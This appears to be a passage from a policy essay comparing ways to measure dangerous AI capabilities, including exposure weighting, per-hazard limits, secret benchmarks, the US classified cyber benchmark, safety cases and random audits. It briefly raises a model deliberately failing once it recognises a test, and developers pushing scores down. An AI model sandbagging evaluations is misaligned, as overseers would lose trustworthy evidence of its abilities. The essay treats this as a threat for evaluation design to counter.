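Yu and colleagues propose making pass-or-fail rates more informative by taking account of how often people make each kind of request:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of the requests for hateful and toxic content on a benchmark. Such requests made up 0.14% of a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the 4.9% it did not refuse by 0.14% gives about 0.007%, or 7 unrefused requests in every 100,000 queries.

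Two of the table's four printed results don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79% give 0.0015, but the table has 0.0115. For sexual content, 84.8% and 5.93% give 0.0090, but the table has 0.0012. These errors change the ranking, because exposure to violence is almost ten times as large as exposure to sexual content in the printed figures but about a sixth as large when calculated correctly. Yu and colleagues' general point still holds, because refusal rates between 81% and 98% correspond to exposures that differ by a factor of about 800.

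Exposure doesn't measure severity, so Yu and colleagues also estimate the cost of failures in a worked example. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright requests. They multiply this rate by the share of queries that are relevant attempts (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The expected cost is about $14,000 a year. If damages are $2.9 million per case, near the top of the range they consider, the cost exceeds $1.2 million a year. In this example, uncertainty about severity affects the estimate far more than any likely error in the benchmark.

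These estimates also depend on how popular a model is. In Yu and colleagues' own test of mental-health advice for American teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Such estimates are useful for deciding where an improvement would help the most people, but they don't show which model is more dangerous.

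A more basic problem with exposure weighting is that there is hardly any data on how common catastrophic misuse is. Suppose researchers look through a million conversations and find no serious attempt to make a biological weapon. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million (the upper end of a 95% interval), which would mean about 300 attempts a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. One successful attempt could matter more than every other harm in the table. Exposure weighting therefore suits common harms much better than rare disasters.

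### A separate limit for each hazard

A developer can avoid the problem of averages by publishing a profile that gives each hazard its own score and limit. A model with a very high virology score would then exceed the virology limit even if it scored badly on hacking.

Some developers already work roughly this way. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology seven months before it did so in hacking, and xAI added filters for biology but not for hacking. Neither company could have worked out which safeguards to build from a single average. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking likewise showed up on a hacking test but barely on the general index.

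Profiles take more work than a single score, because somebody has to build and maintain a good test for every hazard. They also produce more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of exceeding each of nine limits by luck, it has a 37% chance of exceeding at least one. Retesting the model on any hazard where it exceeded the limit would cut this to about 2%, if the errors in the two tests are independent.

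Separate limits still require value judgements. Whoever sets them has to decide how much danger is acceptable for each hazard, even though nobody has to combine deaths and stolen money in one formula. Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing from fields with established severity scales, such as trauma medicine. For their mental-health test, they took a clinical scale with four levels of urgency and used expert judgement to give the levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Because the weights are explicit, readers can dispute them, for example if they think the top level should count for more than ten times the second-lowest.

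### Private and rotating questions

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them to raise or lower its score. Gray Swan keeps its cheating tasks private for this reason. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a testbed that scores models on withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Nearly half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so even if none of the four private ones had been, that result would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

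Saturation is also the wrong way to judge whether secrecy works. Secrecy is meant to ensure that a score reflects ability rather than practice on the questions. If models become expert in virology, they will do well on a virology test even if its questions have stayed secret. To check whether a score reflects ability, testers can give a model both public and private questions of equal difficulty. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with WMDP and found little difference, but they tested only two models, and before developers had much reason to lower their models' scores.

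Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model to refuse everything about viruses, or a model from failing on purpose once it recognises a test. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to record the questions as testers send them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing part of a hidden test at regular intervals to limit the damage from a leak. They base this partly on a few benchmarks that have lasted well, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time. If harder new questions lower a model's score by 5 points, the model will look less dangerous even though its ability hasn't changed. Testers can correct for this by keeping some old questions in each round, though these are the most likely to have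 leaked.

### The classified American benchmark

The United States has gone furthest in keeping benchmarks secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified benchmarking process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits the benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help with a pandemic virus but was mediocre at hacking would score low.

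The agencies also have to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so the government can't use a high score to block a release under this programme.

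Officials appear to have finished the voluntary part on time or nearly so. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework for working with developers was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It is harder to establish whether the benchmark was ready, because the benchmark and its threshold are classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. The framework isn't classified, but the government had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

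Developers appear to have mostly cooperated. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Others in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefings wouldn't take part because they knew too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models but didn't say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A company that agreed to the arrangement may not have handed over a model, and there is no public count of the models submitted.

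Taking part is voluntary, but a developer can't opt out of the NSA's judgement. Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides with a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA would presumably need a developer's help to test a model before release, so the complaint applies mainly to models that are already available.

The argument for classifying such a test is serious. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, and a published hacking test could give attackers ideas. But Hickok objects that researchers, journalists and smaller companies can't find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Ho and Berg could spot a possible flaw in Anthropic's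 biology threshold only because Anthropic had published it, and few people could spot a similar mistake by the NSA.

The secrecy has also led to a legal dispute. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a September lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the testing framework by the group Protect Democracy. No public evidence shows that officials have misused the benchmark, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

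One compromise is to let more people with security clearances check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra review would take more time and resources, and the public would still have to trust people it can't question, but someone outside the NSA could catch errors.

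Independent assessors wouldn't fix the framework's limited coverage. It applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and doesn't clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and once they are released the government can download and test them without anyone's permission. But by then attackers can download them too, and nobody can recall them. An early test would be most valuable for an open model with unusual hacking ability.

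American testing may also be making it harder for others to check the results. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. AISI didn't receive Claude Mythos 5.1, though it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The administration made the request because it wanted to secure American systems first. But delaying AISI could leave the public with less information about the models, because AISI publishes many of its results and the NSA's benchmark is secret.

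A high score on this benchmark has few consequences, so developers have little reason to cheat. That protects it from Goodhart's law for now. If a future government delayed releases based on the score, developers would have a stronger motive to lower it, and outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether they had.

### Trials, safety arguments and evaluators inside companies

Uplift trials address the gap between a model's score and what people can do with the model. They provide the most direct evidence available, but they are slow and need many participants when success is rare. A trial would need about 430 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. The laboratory trial of novices had 153 people in total. No developer could run such a large trial for every new version of a model, so trials make most sense for models that cheaper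 tests have already flagged. Researchers could also check how well those cheaper tests predict uplift by running trials with several models whose scores differ widely.

In a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, the developer has to set out why the model is safe enough to release and support each step with evidence. This addresses a different weakness of relying on a score, which is that the steps between the score and the release decision go unstated. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't plan a full attack, that filters would block most requests for help with one, and that staff would notice anyone who kept trying. A benchmark score would support only the first claim, and a reviewer could see what the other two depended on.

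Such arguments mostly take expert time, both to write and to attack. They can also sound more certain than they are. If a conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the conclusion is only 77% likely to hold. METR's review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 is some evidence that the method can work, since METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report in response. But a company has a strong incentive to write a persuasive document, and a reviewer may not notice that a claim is missing.

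Evaluators who work inside a company can check things that no outside test would reveal, such as results from unreleased models or whether staff ignored a warning. METR's work at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI both relied on this access, but the companies controlled it and could remove material from the public reports.

A longer contract would help, especially if the company couldn't end it after a critical report. An agreed right to publish conclusions would also help, even when the evidence has to stay private. Without these terms, the arrangement could reassure the public while giving the evaluators little power. Too few people have the skills for this work to cover every developer. No comparison yet shows that companies with resident evaluators make safer decisions than those without them.

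Secret or resident testing doesn't fix a badly chosen test. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such assessments are "only as good as the threat models behind them". A threat model is an account of who might attack, how, and with what help. If it leaves out patient attackers with large computing budgets, a secret test will understate the danger, as a public one would.

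### The practical case for one number

All these alternatives take more work than a single score, and most are harder to explain. A member of parliament with ten minutes to prepare can understand that one model has twice the time horizon of another. She is unlikely to read a 100-page safety argument, and she may struggle with nine scores on different scales.

A published number also makes it easier to hold a company to its commitments. xAI's limit on dishonesty served this purpose until the company replaced it with an overall judgement. If a company reports results on the same test for every model, outsiders can also see how much its models have improved.

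A single number is most useful as an early alarm that triggers fuller study. Suppose a government has 100 new models, of which 5 are seriously dangerous, and a full study of each model is expensive. If a cheap index flags 20 models and catches 4 of the 5, the government saves 80 studies but misses one dangerous model. Lowering the trigger so that it flags 40 might catch all five and still save 60 studies. An index can be useful in this way without measuring danger well, as long as it ranks the dangerous models somewhere near the top.

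The trigger should also come early enough to leave time for the fuller study. Yu and colleagues recommend safety margins like those engineers use, because a benchmark may understate the risk in real use. If a government worries about models that can complete 32-hour hacking tasks, and the time horizon doubles every four months, a trigger at 8 hours gives it about eight months' warning. If the horizon doubles every two and a half months, as it might with a larger computing budget, the government gets only about five months.

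An alarm of this kind fails when a dangerous model scores low, either because it is specialised or because somebody has pushed the score down. A separate alarm for each major hazard would catch more of the specialised models. To catch manipulation, testers could also study a random sample of the models that didn't trigger the alarm. If they picked one in ten, a developer who manipulated the scores of five models would have a 41% chance of having at least one studied, which may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose. Random checks would also show how often the alarm misses dangerous models, which testers can't learn by studying only the models it flags.
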